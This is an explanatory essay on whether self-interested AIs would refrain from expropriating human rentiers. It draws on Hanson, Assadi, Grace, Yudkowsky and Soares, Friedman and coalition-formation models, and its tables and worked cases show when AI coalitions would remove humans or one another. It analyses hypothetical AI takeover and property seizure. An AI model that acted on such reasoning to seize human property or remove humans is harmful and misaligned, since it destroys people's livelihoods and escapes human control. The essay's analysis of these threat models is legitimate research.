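# Whether expropriating humans would threaten advanced AIs' own property security

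## What is the claim that robbing humans would endanger AI owners, and what is the reply?

Artificial intelligence may one day do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, while people still own much of the world's land, companies and savings. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether humans could keep that property once AIs had the power to take it. Some argue that AIs would leave it alone out of self-interest, because AIs that own things need property to be safe. If AIs seized everything humans own, every owner, including the AIs, would learn that property is not safe. This is called the precedent argument. Others answer with the outgroup reply, which is that AIs could rob humans, stop there, and go on trusting one another. "Outgroup" is social psychologists' term for people outside one's own group.

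Since 2009, the economist Robin Hanson has defended a form of the claim that robbing humans would endanger AI owners. The blogger Guive Assadi revived it in a post he last edited in January 2026. The debate draws more on economics and game theory than on computer science because it concerns how owners expect one another to behave.

### The assumed world

In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, agreed on a scenario. It is about 2100, and there are many kinds of AI, with goals stable enough to last from one deal to the next. They earn wages, sign contracts, and hold shares, land and bonds. For a few decades they worked beside humans, because they were better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and they became part of the human system of property. Now they do practically all the work. Humans live on the proceeds of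 the land, ordinary companies, and suppliers of data and computing power to the AI industry that they own, but they do not own the AIs.

An owner who lives off property this way, without doing work that others need, is a rentier. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, describes a similar end state, in which nobody buys human labour and human income has to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate. He thinks such an economy might double every month or so, compared with about every fifteen years today, and that asset values would grow about as fast. A human with a modest portfolio could therefore become very rich, while one without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

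The argument depends on there being many AIs that own property themselves. Assadi points out that an AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose from a collapse of property law. His post proposes extending ownership to future AIs, but not to the models of early 2026, which in his view lacked persistent desires.

### Terms

Expropriation means taking an owner's property without consent and without full payment, by force or by changing the law. Burglary is expropriation, and so is a parliament voting to give one family's farm to the neighbours for nothing. A city does not expropriate a householder when it forces a sale to make room for a road, as long as it pays the full price.

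Property security is an owner's justified confidence that it will keep what it holds. A baker who feels secure buys an oven that will take ten years to pay for itself. Assadi gives the example of a restaurant owner who might not bother to clean the floors because they think somebody may take the place away tomorrow.

A coalition here is a group of agents acting together to protect property or to seize it. Neighbours can form one to stop thieves from robbing any house on the street, or to rob the one house whose owner is weak. In the assumed world, no single AI can defeat all the others, so large-scale theft requires a coalition, as protection does.

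A focal point is the solution people expect one another to choose when they must coordinate without agreeing first. Two friends without phones who lose each other in a railway station may both walk to the big clock. It is no better a meeting place than any bench, but each expects the other to think of it. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, treats secure property as a focal point because owners respect and defend existing titles when they expect everyone else to do the same. On this account, property can stay secure without affection, shared values or a balance of force, but only as long as those expectations last.

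### The precedent argument

Hanson's 2009 version compares humans to a retiree who has to move to another country. Someone still working would benefit from a place that values his skills, but a retiree looks for people he likes, low prices, and a country that keeps predation in check, so that he need not fear for his life or savings. Hanson thought humans would likewise have little to sell to robots vastly more capable than themselves, so they should care less about whether the robots shared their values than about whether the robots were law-abiding enough to respect their property. As long as the AIs kept the peace among themselves by the same law that protected humans, humans could expect a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

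The comparison shows what humans can hope for, but not why AIs would keep obeying that law once they could rewrite it. Hanson gave a reason in a later piece, *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. He recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, under which older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts simply and consistently, the practice would become entrenched in law. Descendants would then hesitate to break it, because one breach might weaken contracts more widely and threaten the larger social orders built on them. He conceded to Chalmers that this would not work in every scenario. He also repeated his advice from 2010 to use the same or similar institutions for disputes among AIs as for disputes between AIs and humans, and to make the division between "them"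 and "us" less salient. The second recommendation suggests that he already saw the argument's weakest point, which is that AIs might treat humans as a separate group.

Assadi argues that if a coalition of superhuman AIs violently expropriated humans, each member would have to wonder whether it might be next. The members would suffer even if nobody touched their holdings, because frightened owners stop working and investing, which leaves less to buy. He compares this to the other forty-nine American states seizing Alaska, whose property he values at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. Those states have enough votes to amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly out of fellow feeling, but the main reason is that total expropriation of one state would destroy trust in property rights everywhere else.

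Assadi's argument does not require AIs to want anything from human workers. In his account, humans could live entirely on income from their property, protected by the AIs' interest in working capital markets. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, as Assadi reads them, instead expect AIs to go on buying human labour. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, proposes giving AIs the rights to contract, hold property and sue.

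A simplified calculation shows roughly how likely later ruin must be for the argument to work. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all property, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already own. An AI with wealth *w* then has *w*/(1 − *h*). If the seizure also creates a chance *p* that this AI later loses everything, its expected wealth is (1 − *p*)*w*/(1 − *h*), which is more than *w* only if *p* is smaller than *h*. So if humans own 5 per cent of all property, a 5 per cent chance of ruin cancels the gain, and any losses from fighting or reduced trade lower that threshold. If humans own half, seizure is more tempting, because the chance of ruin would have to be 50 per cent to cancel the gain. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest it. By this calculation, his argument grows stronger as the human share shrinks, provided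 that *p* does not shrink too.

### The outgroup reply

Critics accept that AIs would need secure property among themselves but deny that this security must extend to humans. They argue that humans are easy to distinguish from AIs, so a coalition of AIs could take everything from them under a rule that never applies to AIs. Other AIs watching would learn only that human property is unsafe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this position in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see no contradiction in an AI betraying human owners while dealing honestly with AI owners. On this view, *p* in the calculation above is close to zero, and AIs gain from seizing human property whenever it is worth more than the effort of taking it.

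Assadi considers this possibility. He says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they would gain by moving to a different focal point, and he lists three candidates: property for a single superintelligence, property for whichever entities have superhuman powers of coordination, and property for AIs simply because they are AIs. The last is his version of the outgroup reply. He rejects it, but his grounds are largely historical and open to challenge.

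### Cases the dispute leaves out

Assadi concedes that a single dominant AI would have no fellow owners to alarm. He writes that an agent able to kill off humanity unaided and then build whatever it needed would have no instrumental reason to leave anyone's property alone. In the AXRP interview, he extended this concession to a well-coordinated society of AIs that very quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy and no longer depended on it. Filan asked about two intermediate cases, one AI that pulls ahead slowly and twenty that pull ahead fast. Assadi thought both were more dangerous than gradual progress among many AIs, but less dangerous than one AI that pulls ahead fast.

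It can be hard to say how many AIs there are. If Anyone Builds It treats any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as one AI, so a million copies working towards the same end count as one. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how several AIs might become one, for instance by jointly building a successor that represents all their goals, or by merging their minds to avoid wasteful competition. The precedent argument could therefore stop applying to a world that starts out with many AI owners.

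Estimates of how likely the exception is vary widely. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software in a runaway loop, at 5 to 10 per cent. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks the data, which he calls extremely noisy, give about even odds that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. He then lowers his estimate because the stock of chips would be fixed during such an explosion and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. Hanson's 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, excerpted in Panickssery (2023), puts the chance of one self-improving AI running out of control at much less than one per cent. Yudkowsky and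 Soares say it is hard to predict whether a single dominant AI will emerge. Hanson's and Assadi's figures are personal judgements made before most of the AI progress of 2026, and a reader who finds them too low should give the precedent argument correspondingly less weight.

A lone AI might still spare humans for another reason. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model of an acquisitive superintelligence to argue that a monopolist would have an "encompassing interest" in what humanity produces, much as a secure autocrat would rather tax his subjects than ruin them. But that interest would protect producers, not rentiers who produce nothing.

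The dispute also does not concern AIs that value human welfare for its own sake, since they need no selfish reason to spare anyone. Filan argued in the interview that if developers can train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, they can presumably train AIs not to rob people. Assadi agreed that his proposal would add little to human safety if such training were guaranteed to work forever. He expects such training to work well on early AIs and then wear off as later generations drift away from the values of the first. Humans would then rely on property as the safeguard.

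The argument also fails if an AI wants to ruin humans so much that it would accept the damage to its own security. Assadi acknowledges that some goals would lead AIs to rebel whatever rights they had, but he thinks the goals usually raised in debates about AI risk are different. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips, for example, could work, invest and buy them.

### Where the two sides part

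What remains is a world of many AIs, self-interested and indifferent to humans, and there the disagreement comes down to four things.

Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, argues that fear would spread from the victims to other owners, since one successful expropriation of a minority makes the next easier to organise. Filan doubted this. He said he could imagine being next if Alaskans were robbed, because his position is much like theirs, whereas an AI that does valuable work is in a very different position from a human who does none.

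The outgroup reply also depends on every AI recognising the line between humans and AIs, and on no later coalition redrawing it to exclude some AIs too. Assadi asks why the world should split into AIs against humans at all, when mixed coalitions or rival all-AI coalitions are also possible.

The two sides also differ over whether AIs expect to become obsolete. Assadi replied to Filan that the weakest AIs will one day be in the same position as humans, with savings but no useful work, so they would be foolish to help establish a norm that allows the useless to be liquidated. This argument is much weaker if owners can upgrade AIs indefinitely, or if progress stops.

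Last, AIs may or may not need to rely on past conduct to trust one another. Humans judge a business partner largely by past conduct, so a known thief loses business. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be able to inspect each other's minds, or to redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty. An AI's partners would then learn little from its past treatment of humans that they could not check directly. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs would still have to predict one another's behavior from their records.

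## Why would taking one group's property make other owners feel less safe?

Katja Grace argues that in a world with many AIs and many people, an AI thinking about robbing someone also has to consider what all the other AIs will do. She objects to working out what one powerful AI would do to one person, then assuming the result holds for many of each. With only those two, an AI that could put the person's house to better use would seem to gain by taking it whenever the house is worth more than the cost of taking it plus anything the owner would have produced.

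### Law as a promise to side with the victim

Grace starts from a world without law, in which no agent is stronger than all the rest together. The strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The group as a whole would do better without constant fighting, but whichever coalition is strongest at the time gains from stealing, so the fighting continues. In her account, law ends this when the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with the victim of any robbery. A gang that can overpower a household then has to face everyone else in the group too.

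Grace uses the word "law" in a special sense. If politicians made it legal to steal from one nationality, she would count that as breaking the law, because the majority would have deserted people it had promised to protect. Her account therefore covers AIs that take humans' property by vote or by force.

The promise holds as long as most of the group, measured by power, stands by it. Grace thinks that even agents without any kindness would have reason to stand by it, partly because recruiting against it is dangerous. A would-be robber needs a majority on his side before he acts, and anyone he approaches may report him, since keeping quiet also risks punishment. The more accomplices he recruits, the more likely it is that the plan will leak, and the more harshly the rest will want to punish him.

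A successful seizure makes the next one easier to organize. Before any seizure, an owner who hears of a plot expects most others to stay loyal, and so refuses to join. Afterwards, the same owner knows that a majority can form, which makes joining look safer and refusing more dangerous. Many members of the first majority must then worry about being in the next targeted minority, which makes the first seizure less attractive. Some agents may be sure they will always be on the winning side, but Grace points out that this doesn't help them much if they can't find enough others to form a majority.

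The number of powerful agents therefore matters, because three agents that together are as powerful as everyone else could organise a takeover far more easily than millions could. Powerless humans do not make the arrangement unstable as long as many AIs share the power.

Daniel Filan raised a worrying side of the same mechanism in the AXRP interview. Some AIs might try robbery even if it were a bad bet for all of them. He imagined each AI having a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting some kind of expropriation. With a hundred such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39 per cent. Each success would give the others less reason to hold back. Guive Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to prevent it.

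Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, make the promise to help victims more precise with a model in which two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can gain by cheating either of them. The seller still comes out ahead if only the cheated buyer stays away for a round, but not if both do. Each buyer must therefore be willing to give up a round of trade when the other is cheated. That is worthwhile only if both know what counts as cheating, each expects the other to join in, and the shared rules protect each of them often enough to make up for the lost trade. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, had already treated the defence of rights against a government as a coordination problem among citizens, whose differences make it hard to solve without central direction.

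Grace concedes that human history gives only weak support to the idea that law works this way without help from human feelings. People don't rob the left-handed as a group, but most wouldn't want to even if they could do it safely. A better test would be groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals or hated minorities. Grace thinks law gives even them some protection, but says she has not looked into it extensively. She suspects that agents without empathy would find a seizure somewhat easier to organise, and warns that a clear dividing line between victims and everyone else would make it easier still.

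### Why one exception can matter

For Grace's account to work, millions of owners must know which acts they are all supposed to resist. The economist David Friedman explains this in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994) with focal points, an idea he takes from fellow economist Thomas Schelling. Friedman wanted to explain why people respect one another's property even where neither law nor conscience obliges them to.

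Friedman gives an example in a later version of the argument, *A Positive Account of Rights*. Your neighbour announces that he will dump his trash over your fence every week unless you pay him five dollars a week. Clearing it up would cost you ten or twenty dollars' worth of effort, and getting the city to stop him would cost considerably more. Paying looks like the better deal, but Friedman predicts that you will tell him to go to hell and spend far more than five dollars a week fighting him. Once you pay anything, there is no clear limit to what he will demand next. You can both recognise zero as the natural settlement, unlike five dollars, so he believes your refusal and you do not believe his threats.

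Friedman explains Britain's 1982 war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands in the same way. Britain could have moved the few hundred inhabitants to England and supported them for life for much less than the war cost. But other countries could recognise and plan around the rule "defend our boundaries" only if it made no exception for the Falklands.

An AI might defend the property of an owner it does not care about, because every AI in the assumed world relies on the same rule that owners keep what they hold. If a majority makes an exception for humans, an AI that objects to the next exception can no longer simply cite the rule. It has to argue about which exceptions are acceptable, against opponents who each prefer a different answer.

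Friedman's theory is less reassuring for humans than this may suggest, because it assumes that property begins between two people of roughly equal strength, each able to seriously harm the other if attacked. Humans who could not do that would have to depend on AIs to resist on their behalf. Friedman allows for rights of this kind, but the defenders in his example had their own reasons to care. In medieval Iceland, a man's kin protected him against murder by committing to attack any killer who would not pay them compensation.

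Focal points also depend on how the parties categorize the world. If two mathematicians must pick the same number from a list without conferring, they will probably choose 2, because it is the only even prime. Other people are more likely to pick 100. Friedman adds that a mind with enough scope would find something unique about every number, so people can coordinate partly because their minds are limited in similar ways. Humans naturally see "property" as a single category. AIs might find "property belonging to AIs" just as natural, and greater intelligence would not by itself lead them to the broader rule.

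### Fear, lost output and refusal to deal

An AI that took part in a seizure could suffer in three ways. It could fear for its own property, lose out when other owners produce less because they are afraid, or lose partners who refuse to deal with it. These harms do not always occur together, so critics of the precedent argument have to address each one.

Expropriating humans would directly frighten only those AIs that can imagine the same thing happening to them. An AI that is much stronger than its peers, or that does work nobody else can do, may feel little of this fear.

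When others work and invest less, even an AI that nobody could rob can be worse off. If weaker AIs think a coalition may take their data centres, they will put off building new ones, leaving the strong AI less to buy. Assadi's main example of such a collapse is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' confiscation of most Russian land and industry after 1917. Governments have long known about the problem on a smaller scale. The economic historian Avner Greif, in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, quotes King Edward I of England complaining in 1283 that foreign merchants stayed away because the country protected their property badly.

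However, humans in the assumed world do no work, so AIs would lose almost no labour by discouraging them. The loss would have to come from AIs that watched the seizure and feared for their own property, though AIs that were not afraid could also suffer from it.

Others could also refuse to deal with the strongest AIs. Filan and Assadi discussed a case in which the best AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40 per cent, and humans do no work. Assadi thinks that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might stage something like a general strike, or at least demand higher wages to make up for the new risk. The best AIs could survive that, but the extra labour costs might exceed the value of what they took.

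Filan replied that the stronger AIs could then seize the weaker AIs' hardware too, and run more copies of themselves on it. Human conquerors can't copy themselves this way, so conquest may tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to wreck than land, and that weak AIs facing expropriation might destroy their own data centres and leave nothing to steal. He added that small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the stronger AIs would have to rebuild the ones they had just destroyed. Both men considered it an open question how easily AIs could protect valuable computers.

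Medieval trade offers some evidence about what happens when merchants refuse to deal with a ruler. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, a 10 per cent tariff rather than the usual 5. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. Greif notes that merchants the ruler had not directly harmed also took part in such embargoes.

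But he also explains why these boycotts often failed without an organisation behind them. A ruler could rob some merchants and spare others. When some merchants stayed away, the trade of those who remained became more valuable to him, so he had a stronger reason to treat them well, and they had a stronger reason to keep coming. Merchants overcame this by forming guilds that could declare an embargo and punish members who broke it. A strike by weaker AIs would face the same difficulty, because the wages offered to the rest would rise as more of them stopped work. Assadi's general strike therefore needs a way to deal with strikebreakers, but he does not describe one.

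### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Assadi illustrates all three harms with the example of seizing Alaskans' property. Dividing Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property equally among other Americans would give each of them about $3,000. That gain is small compared with the economic catastrophe he expects if people generally lose trust in property.

Filan pointed to three differences between Alaskans and the humans of 2100. Alaskans do useful work, so robbing them would destroy something of value. They own a lot of guns and would put up some resistance. They also resemble other Americans, who can therefore imagine being robbed next. Humans who produce nothing might have none of these protections.

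Assadi only partly conceded the second point, because insurgents and terrorists have often inflicted heavy losses on enemies they could not defeat, and humans might be able to blow up things that AIs want. Filan noted that this threat would grow as AIs acquired more valuable property, though AIs might also become much better at guarding it. Assadi's argument did not depend on this threat. On the question of resemblance, he relied on his point that AIs may become obsolete too.

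Research on how law survives gives Filan some support. In the two-buyer model, the rules have to serve both buyers because the boycott fails if either stays out. Hadfield and Weingast note that the rules need to protect only those whose help makes enforcement effective. *The logic of commitment*, a chapter from a book on the rule of law, gives ancient Athens as an example. Male citizens of every class had equal legal rights because the city needed their arms and numbers to hold powerful men to the law. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no such power, and the law did not treat them as equals. The chapter describes the United States under slavery and, to a lesser extent, segregation as having "the rule of law for whites only". AIs that did not need humans to help enforce the law could run a similar system.

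The same chapter also gives a reason to protect more people than necessary. Power shifts, and a law that serves only the currently powerful may collapse when they lose power. A broader group can defend its rights in a wider range of circumstances, so AIs unsure of their future power might prefer a broad rule. But this argument depends on the extra members adding something to the common defence, and humans with no power would add very little.

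The Alaskan example is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Other Americans have several reasons to leave Alaska alone, including affection, law, habit, the harm a fight would do, and fear that their own property would be taken next. Nobody can tell from this example alone whether that fear would be enough without the other reasons.

### How much fear is enough?

A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about its average outcome, breaks even on the seizure if its chance of losing everything equals the human share of all wealth, *h*, as long as nothing else changes. For illustration, if AIs hold 80 and humans hold 20, an AI that started with 8 ends up with 10 after the seizure. A 20 per cent chance of losing everything brings its expected wealth back to 8.

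If the seizure also frightens owners into working and investing less, so that all property loses a fraction *d* of its value, the break-even chance of ruin becomes 1 − (1 − *h*)/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 10 per cent, the AI in the example has 9 after the seizure instead of 10, and a chance of ruin of about 11 per cent would cancel its gain.

| Human share of all wealth | Break-even chance of ruin, no fall in values | Break-even chance of ruin, values fall by 10% |
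|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 44% |
| 20% | 20% | about 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | seizure loses money even with no risk of ruin |

When humans own a tenth of everything or less, a 10 per cent fall in property values wipes out the whole gain from seizing their share, even for an AI that is certain nobody will ever rob it. Lost output alone could then make seizure a mistake for the strongest AIs.

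Risk aversion lowers the threshold further. Suppose an AI values each doubling of its wealth equally and might lose 90 per cent of its property because of the precedent. If humans held 20 per cent of all property and seizing it didn't reduce asset values, the AI would refuse the seizure once the chance of that loss reached about 10 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would accept a chance of up to about 22 per cent.

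Different AIs would also face different risks. Suppose humans own 20 per cent of all wealth, strong AIs see a 2 per cent chance of being ruined later, and weak AIs see a 30 per cent chance. Ignoring strikes and lost output, the strong AIs gain from the seizure and the weak ones lose. The strong AIs can go ahead alone if they hold 60 per cent of all power, but with 40 per cent they need allies, and the weak AIs have good reason to refuse.

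The calculation compares a world with the seizure to a world without one, but a single AI may not have that choice. If enough others are going to rob humans anyway, an AI that stays out will still face the insecurity and will miss its share of the property. AIs could therefore all join a seizure even if it left every one of them worse off. To prevent that, AIs have to expect one another to refuse, or to punish those who take part, which is the promise Grace describes.

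### Why a shrinking human share cuts both ways

If AIs come to own nearly everything, each will have little reason to risk its own wealth for a share of the last 1 per cent. Similarly, other Americans would gain little by seizing Alaska's property. It is worth less than 1 per cent of the well over $100 trillion that American households own, so even a slight added risk to everyone else's savings would outweigh the gain.

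Alarm may shrink as humans' share of wealth shrinks, though. If humans own almost nothing, few AIs will trade with them or own stock in the same companies, and a seizure may barely move markets. Suppose humans own 20 per cent of all wealth and robbing them would create a 25 per cent chance of ruin for each AI. The AIs should then expect to lose more than they gain. If the human share falls to 1 per cent and the chance of ruin falls to half a per cent, they should expect to gain. So a smaller human share strengthens the argument against expropriation only if alarm falls more slowly than the share does.

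The effort needed to take the property also matters. AIs might not bother to fight over a small amount of wealth. But in an economy that keeps doubling, 1 per cent of all wealth would eventually be an enormous amount, while humans' ability to defend it might hardly grow.

Friedman's theory gives some reason to expect other owners' fear to fall only slowly as losses get smaller. Britain fought for the Falklands because of the rule at stake, even though the islands were worth little. AIs that saw human property as part of the same rule might react just as strongly to the loss of 1 per cent as to the loss of 20. Yet Friedman also says that he regards the tax collector as morally equivalent to a thief, but pays the tax collector and fights the thief because of what he expects other people to resist. People put up with large losses if they come in a familiar form. AIs could raise taxes on land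 or idle savings year after year until humans had little left, and other owners might not feel threatened.

Grace makes a similar point about minorities, who often lose property under the guise of justice even where open robbery would be hard to organise. Assadi's argument is mainly about total, violent expropriation. In the AXRP interview, he accepted that partial expropriation can be economically rational and said he expects some owners to lose property in future wars and revolutions. Humans could therefore lose much of what they own without the kind of open seizure most likely to frighten other owners.

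## Would a coalition of AIs that robbed humans turn on its own members next?

Katja Grace argues that the members of a first majority must worry about being in the next targeted minority. Her argument applies to coalitions whose members cannot make binding promises. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem in dictatorships. A faction that has just thrown out its rivals may promise to stop there, but no court will enforce the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep its promise later.

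In the model, some coalitions that rob an outsider would then turn on their own members, and members who foresee this refuse to take part. Other coalitions can rob an outsider and stop there. The model therefore only partly supports each side of the AI debate. Which kind of coalition the AIs would form depends on how power is divided among them and on whether humans have enough power to affect the outcome.

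### Which coalitions hold together

Each player in the model has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. For a general this might be troops, and for an AI it might be the computers and machines it controls. A winning coalition is one whose members together hold more than half the power of everyone still in the game. It can remove all the other players without losing anything itself, and they lose everything for good. The survivors then face the same situation with fewer players, and a new winning coalition among them can remove others. When the removals end, the remaining players divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

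A self-enforcing coalition is one in which no smaller group could profitably throw out the rest and then hold together itself. Because the definition refers back to itself, it has to be worked out from the smallest coalitions upwards. One player alone is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to throw out. Two players of unequal power never are, because the stronger has more than half and can remove the weaker. Three unequal players are self-enforcing as long as none of them is stronger than the other two combined. No single member can then win alone, and any pair that threw out the third would break up straight away, so its weaker member won't join. (The model rules out exact ties.)

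Who survives depends on which smaller coalitions are both winning and self-enforcing. If there are none, everybody stays. If there are several, the one with the least total power takes over, because a player who belongs to two of them gets a bigger share of the prize in the weaker one.

When all players are nearly equal in power, the only stable coalition sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each double the previous one plus one. A coalition of four is unstable because three members can throw out the fourth and then be safe from one another. Coalitions of five or six are unstable for the same reason. In a coalition of seven, three members are not a majority, and any group of four, five or six that seized control would then shrink to three. No member can be sure of being among those three, so the seven stay together.

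In this model, a coalition of a million nearly equal AIs would shrink to 524,287 members, the largest stable size below a million. Nearly half of the AIs would lose everything, and the rest would then be safe. So robbery can stop without law or goodwill, as the outgroup reply requires. But the robbery doesn't necessarily stop at the line between humans and AIs.

### Two AIs that need humans between them

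The 2008 paper is about people, but its rule applies to any players with power. In the cases below, humans act as a single player, and any group with more than half of the total power decides the outcome.

Suppose two AIs have power 5 and 4, and humans have power 2. The total is 11, so a winning coalition needs more than 5.5, which any two players have together but none has alone. The AIs could therefore remove the humans. But the stronger AI would then have 5 of the remaining 9 and could remove the weaker one. The weaker AI can work this out, so it refuses to join. Humans would not join either AI against the other, because their partner would then remove them, so all three players are safe.

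This is Grace's fear in its simplest form. The weaker AI doesn't care about humans, but it needs their 2 units of power to keep the stronger AI in check. If humans had less than 1 unit, they couldn't help, because the stronger AI would have more than half of all the power and could remove both of the others at once.

### Three AIs that do not

Suppose there is also a third AI, so that the AIs have power 5, 4 and 3, and human power is only 0.5. The three AIs then have 12 of the total 12.5, and none is stronger than the other two combined. Once humans are gone, no single AI can take over, and no pair will form against the third because the pair's weaker member would be removed next. The AIs can therefore remove humans and stop. No rival coalition prevents this, because in any trio that includes humans, one AI has more than half the trio's power. For example, the two weaker AIs and humans have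 7.5 together, of which one AI has 4.

Each AI in this case can ask whether it might be next and correctly answer no.

If humans instead have a power of 2.5, the two weaker AIs join with them and remove the strongest AI. Together the three hold 9.5 of the total 14.5, which is a majority, and the AI with 4 cannot overpower the AI with 3 and humans combined. All four possible trios are now winning and self-enforcing, and this one takes over because it has the least power. The AI with 4 gets 42 per cent of the prize with humans as partners, against 33 per cent in a coalition of the three AIs. It sides with humans because they take the smallest share of the prize, not because it wishes to protect them.

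The outcome switches when human power passes 1, the difference in power between the two weaker AIs. Below 1, the AI with power 4 is stronger than humans and the AI with power 3 combined, so those two would be safe in a coalition with it only when human power is above 1. Applying the same rule to other amounts of human power gives the full range of outcomes.

| Human power (AIs have 5, 4 and 3) | Who is removed | Who is left |
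|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Humans | All three AIs |
| Between 1 and 5 | The strongest AI | Humans and the two weaker AIs |
| Between 5 and 12 | Humans | All three AIs |
| Above 12 | All three AIs | Humans |

In the third row, humans are the strongest single player, and the AIs unite against them for the same reason that two AIs and humans united against the AI with 5. If humans' power slowly fell from the top of this range to the bottom, they would pass through two dangerous stretches with a safer one in between. The numbers are only an example, but they show that more power doesn't always make a player safer.

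### When fear of being next protects humans

More generally, under majority rule, adding one player to a self-enforcing coalition, or removing one, always leaves a coalition that is not self-enforcing. Suppose the AIs would hold together on their own, and humans join as one more player. Either the AIs or humans then have more than half the power, and that side could throw out the other and hold together. So the larger group isn't stable, and somebody will lose out, though not always humans.

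It follows that, in this model, whenever a group of AIs and humans is stable and everyone in it is safe, the AIs would start removing one another if the humans disappeared. AIs' fear of being next protects humans when removing them would upset a balance among the AIs, but it may not protect humans who are too weak to affect that balance.

Even very weak humans can be worth keeping if the AIs are closely matched. Suppose three AIs have power of 5, 4.9 and 4.8, and humans have 0.2, a little over 1 per cent of the total. With humans' help, the AI with 4.8 can stop the AI with 4.9 from overpowering it. These two AIs therefore keep humans and remove the strongest AI.

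But this protection is fragile, because it works only if the AIs that fear being robbed are needed for a majority. If we add two more AIs, with power 4.7 and 4.6, the three weakest AIs hold 14.1 of the total 24.2. They can rob humans and the two strongest AIs, then stop. The two strongest AIs would want to defend humans, since they are about to be robbed as well, but they don't have enough power to do it.

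Better protection among AIs can also make humans less safe. The 2008 model allows for rules that require more than a bare majority, such as one where removing anyone takes more than two-thirds of the power. In the first case, with AIs at 5 and 4 and humans at 2, the AIs have 82 per cent of the total, so they can still remove humans. But the stronger AI would then have only 56 per cent of what was left and could not remove its partner. The weaker AI therefore no longer needs humans for its own safety and has no reason not to help remove them. In other cases, the stricter rule can protect humans. With AIs at 5, 4 and 3 and humans at 2.5, a two-thirds rule keeps all four players safe.

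Humans are safe in that first case only because the AIs cannot trust each other. A binding promise between the AIs at 5 and 4 never to attack each other would have the same effect as the two-thirds rule, because the weaker one could then help rob humans without risk.

### Do real players think this far ahead?

The model assumes that players work out every later round before they move. Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested part of this assumption in an experiment, reported in *Too Big to Prevail*. One strong player and three weak ones could win a sum of money by forming a coalition with a majority of the votes. In one version, they made a binding agreement on both the members and the split. In another, they chose the members first and negotiated the split afterwards, when anyone with more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes could impose a split. A strong player with more than twice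 the votes of a weak one could then keep all the money if it had only one partner.

When agreements were binding, giving the strong player extra votes did not significantly change its chance of being in the winning coalition. When they were not, that chance fell significantly once the player was strong enough to dictate the split. Letting players discuss the split beforehand did not prevent this. So people do avoid partners who could turn on them, at least when that could happen at the next step. The experiment did not test whether people would protect a third party to avoid becoming targets later, which is what humans would need AIs to do.

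History suggests that such fears are often justified. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. They also cite research finding that many of these regimes rest on a balance between factions that cannot defeat each other, rather than on one person's unlimited rule. Both findings fit the 2008 model, but neither shows that the factions spared anyone weaker to keep the balance.

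### When taking property also means taking power

In the 2008 model, robbing somebody doesn't make the robber stronger. It can in the "pillage games" of *Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist James Jordan, where power changes as property changes hands. Any coalition can rob a less powerful one, and the robbery always succeeds and uses up no resources. In the simplest version, a coalition's power is the total wealth of its members. Players who neither gain nor lose from a robbery stay out of it.

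*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung 2008) restates Jordan's result for this version. The lasting divisions of wealth are those in which every player owns either nothing or a share from the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In one such division, one AI owns half the wealth, a second AI owns a quarter, and humans own the other quarter. The first AI could rob humans if the second stood aside, but it would then own three-quarters of the wealth and could rob the second too. The second AI therefore sides with humans, and together they own half, which is just enough to stop the attack.

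Here an AI that nobody is attacking joins the defence because it expects to be next, so the prospect of later seizures deters the first. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, explain that foresight is built into Jordan's solution. Jordan proved that a set of divisions is stable in his sense only if those divisions are also the ones that would last among players who share consistent expectations about what follows each robbery. In Jung's account, members who expect to end up worse off will not join.

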